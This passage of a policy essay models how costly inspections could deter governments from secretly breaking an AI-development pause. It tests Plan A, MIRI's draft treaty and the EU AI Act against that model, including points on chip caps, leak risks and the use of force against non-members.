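This falls to 2.5 when *p* is about 32%, so inspectors can deter a government without being sure of catching it. But inspections cost money. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so neither will spend more than that. At Gan's assumed price, this pays for inspections that find a secret project after 18 months on average:

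| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months in which inspectors must find a secret project | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into a planned 36-month pause. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, by which time a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the pause ended. If they cost twice as much, there would be no agreement. A two-month delay in restarting would shorten cooperation to 10.9 months. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and checking that they did, would extend it to 25.5 months, because cooperation would then be safer and worth more.

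These dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the values and costs without evidence about what either government wants. The most doubtful assumption is that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a disaster. In the main example, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, after its planned restart. If only the final level mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat. But under most changes to the numbers, a pause still gets harder to police as long as chips keep accumulating.

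A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard for a treaty against extinction. It is enough to deter a government that weighs gains against losses as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as many inspections at the start of the pause, more than three times as many as either country would pay for.

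In Gan's model, a treaty is harder to enforce when the danger is very high. The treaty relies on the threat to resume the race if the other side cheats. When Gan puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 80%, the leader would rather let its rival go ahead than race too, so its threat isn't credible. The treaty then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race survivable. MIRI proposes responding to cheating with sabotage or air strikes instead, which Gan doesn't model.

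### The test for Plan A

In July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is as good as the best human experts, and start again in 2040. AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 plan a* calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and he and Larsen also co-wrote *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that the American vice-president read.

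Gan sets three conditions for such a plan. Each country must believe that the other would resume development if it detected cheating. Inspections must be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept. Catching up must also continue to take longer than finding a secret project and responding to it. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. That doesn't prove the plan would fail, because its pause begins at a different stage of development and governments would have six years beforehand to make inspections cheaper.

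They may need all six. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the commentator Dave Friedman says the plan needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power and that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential inspection systems don't exist. Even 99% coverage might leave out a lot of computing power. If the world had 20 million AI chips (an invented figure), the undeclared 1% would be 200,000 chips, twenty times as many as in the example data centre. Anyone who could bring them together could do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training in a day and a half.

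The most direct way to slow the process Gan describes would be to limit the number of new chips. If the total number of chips stopped growing, a secret project in the fourth year would have no more computing power than one in the first. MIRI's draft treaty lets its council cap chip production, though a cap would be expensive for chip makers and for everyone who uses existing AI.

A pause would also be hard to time. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which is too fast for an agreement even to start at the assumed cost. So the United States would find a pause easiest to police while China is well behind, but that is also when China would have the most reason to object to freezing the gap.

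Elections could also make it hard for the US to keep a pact. Plan A's deal would be left to the president who takes office in 2029, and its pause would outlast that president even after two terms. A formal treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, but a later president could quite easily drop a less formal agreement. China's government doesn't face that problem, but its rivals can't rely on a free press or an opposition to expose any cheating.

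### Leaks, surveillance and force

Inspectors who can check whether a data centre is obeying the rules can probably also learn about the models inside it or how to attack it. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is rare. His own model leaves out this risk and counts only the money spent on inspections. If countries treated the risk of leaks as equivalent to a 75% rise in the cost of each inspection, the agreement in his main example would collapse on the first day. Chips that could prove what they were doing without revealing the model would help a great deal, but each country would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the design.

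Other critics fear that inspection would be too intrusive, and some readers of Plan A called its chip tracking Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that people in the technology industry often claim that only a world dictatorship could enforce fairly ordinary regulation. (The blog's author contributed some of the plan's text.) This is a good reply for chips, because the limits would affect very few individuals, and governments already register explosives and radioactive material without monitoring everyone's communications.

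The reply is weaker for controls on research, because a government without independent courts could target dissidents with the powers it was given to monitor scientists. MIRI's draft would also give the United States and China joint control over everyone else's large computing projects, possibly for decades. Plan A is designed to spread power across more companies and countries. Anyone who counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom does, should want the research controls to expire unless the United States and China both renew them, even though this would make a halt easier to abandon.

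Countries outside the pact are the hardest problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for mainly giving powerful states better information about when to use force. In the scenario, a training method is banned if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, think it unsafe, so weak countries have little say. MIRI answers that nearly every country would join once the United States and China had, and that economic sanctions could persuade the rest.

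That may be right about a small country that has to import all its chips, but it is much less convincing about Russia or India, which have nuclear weapons and could treat an attack on a data centre as an act of war. Strikes can also make inspection harder. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who then knew less about what was left. A treaty that relied on bombing nuclear powers could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent, so its members would do better to offer such countries a vote or a share of the benefits.

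### The AI Act by the same standard

The AI Act would compare poorly with the weapons treaties on verification. Companies calculate their own compute use, and the AI Office does not meter their data centres. If a provider trained a model with 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and reported 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, it would avoid the presumption of systemic risk until somebody noticed. The model rules don't let the Office inspect premises, so it is in much the same position as the nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991, who could check only what they had been told about.

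The Act needs less certainty than a treaty, though. Once a model is on sale, the Office can test it without relying on the provider's claims. A company is also easier to check than a government, because it has no secret service, its staff can report it, and it can't withdraw from European law while still selling in Europe. Secrecy is a much bigger problem when a model stays inside the company, because the Office then depends almost entirely on what the developer discloses.

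The AI Office doesn't look for hidden data centres. A treaty whose inspectors found only half of them would therefore cover a danger that the Act doesn't address, even though critics often reject a treaty because inspectors might miss one. This assumes that the treaty wouldn't start a war or collapse after two years.
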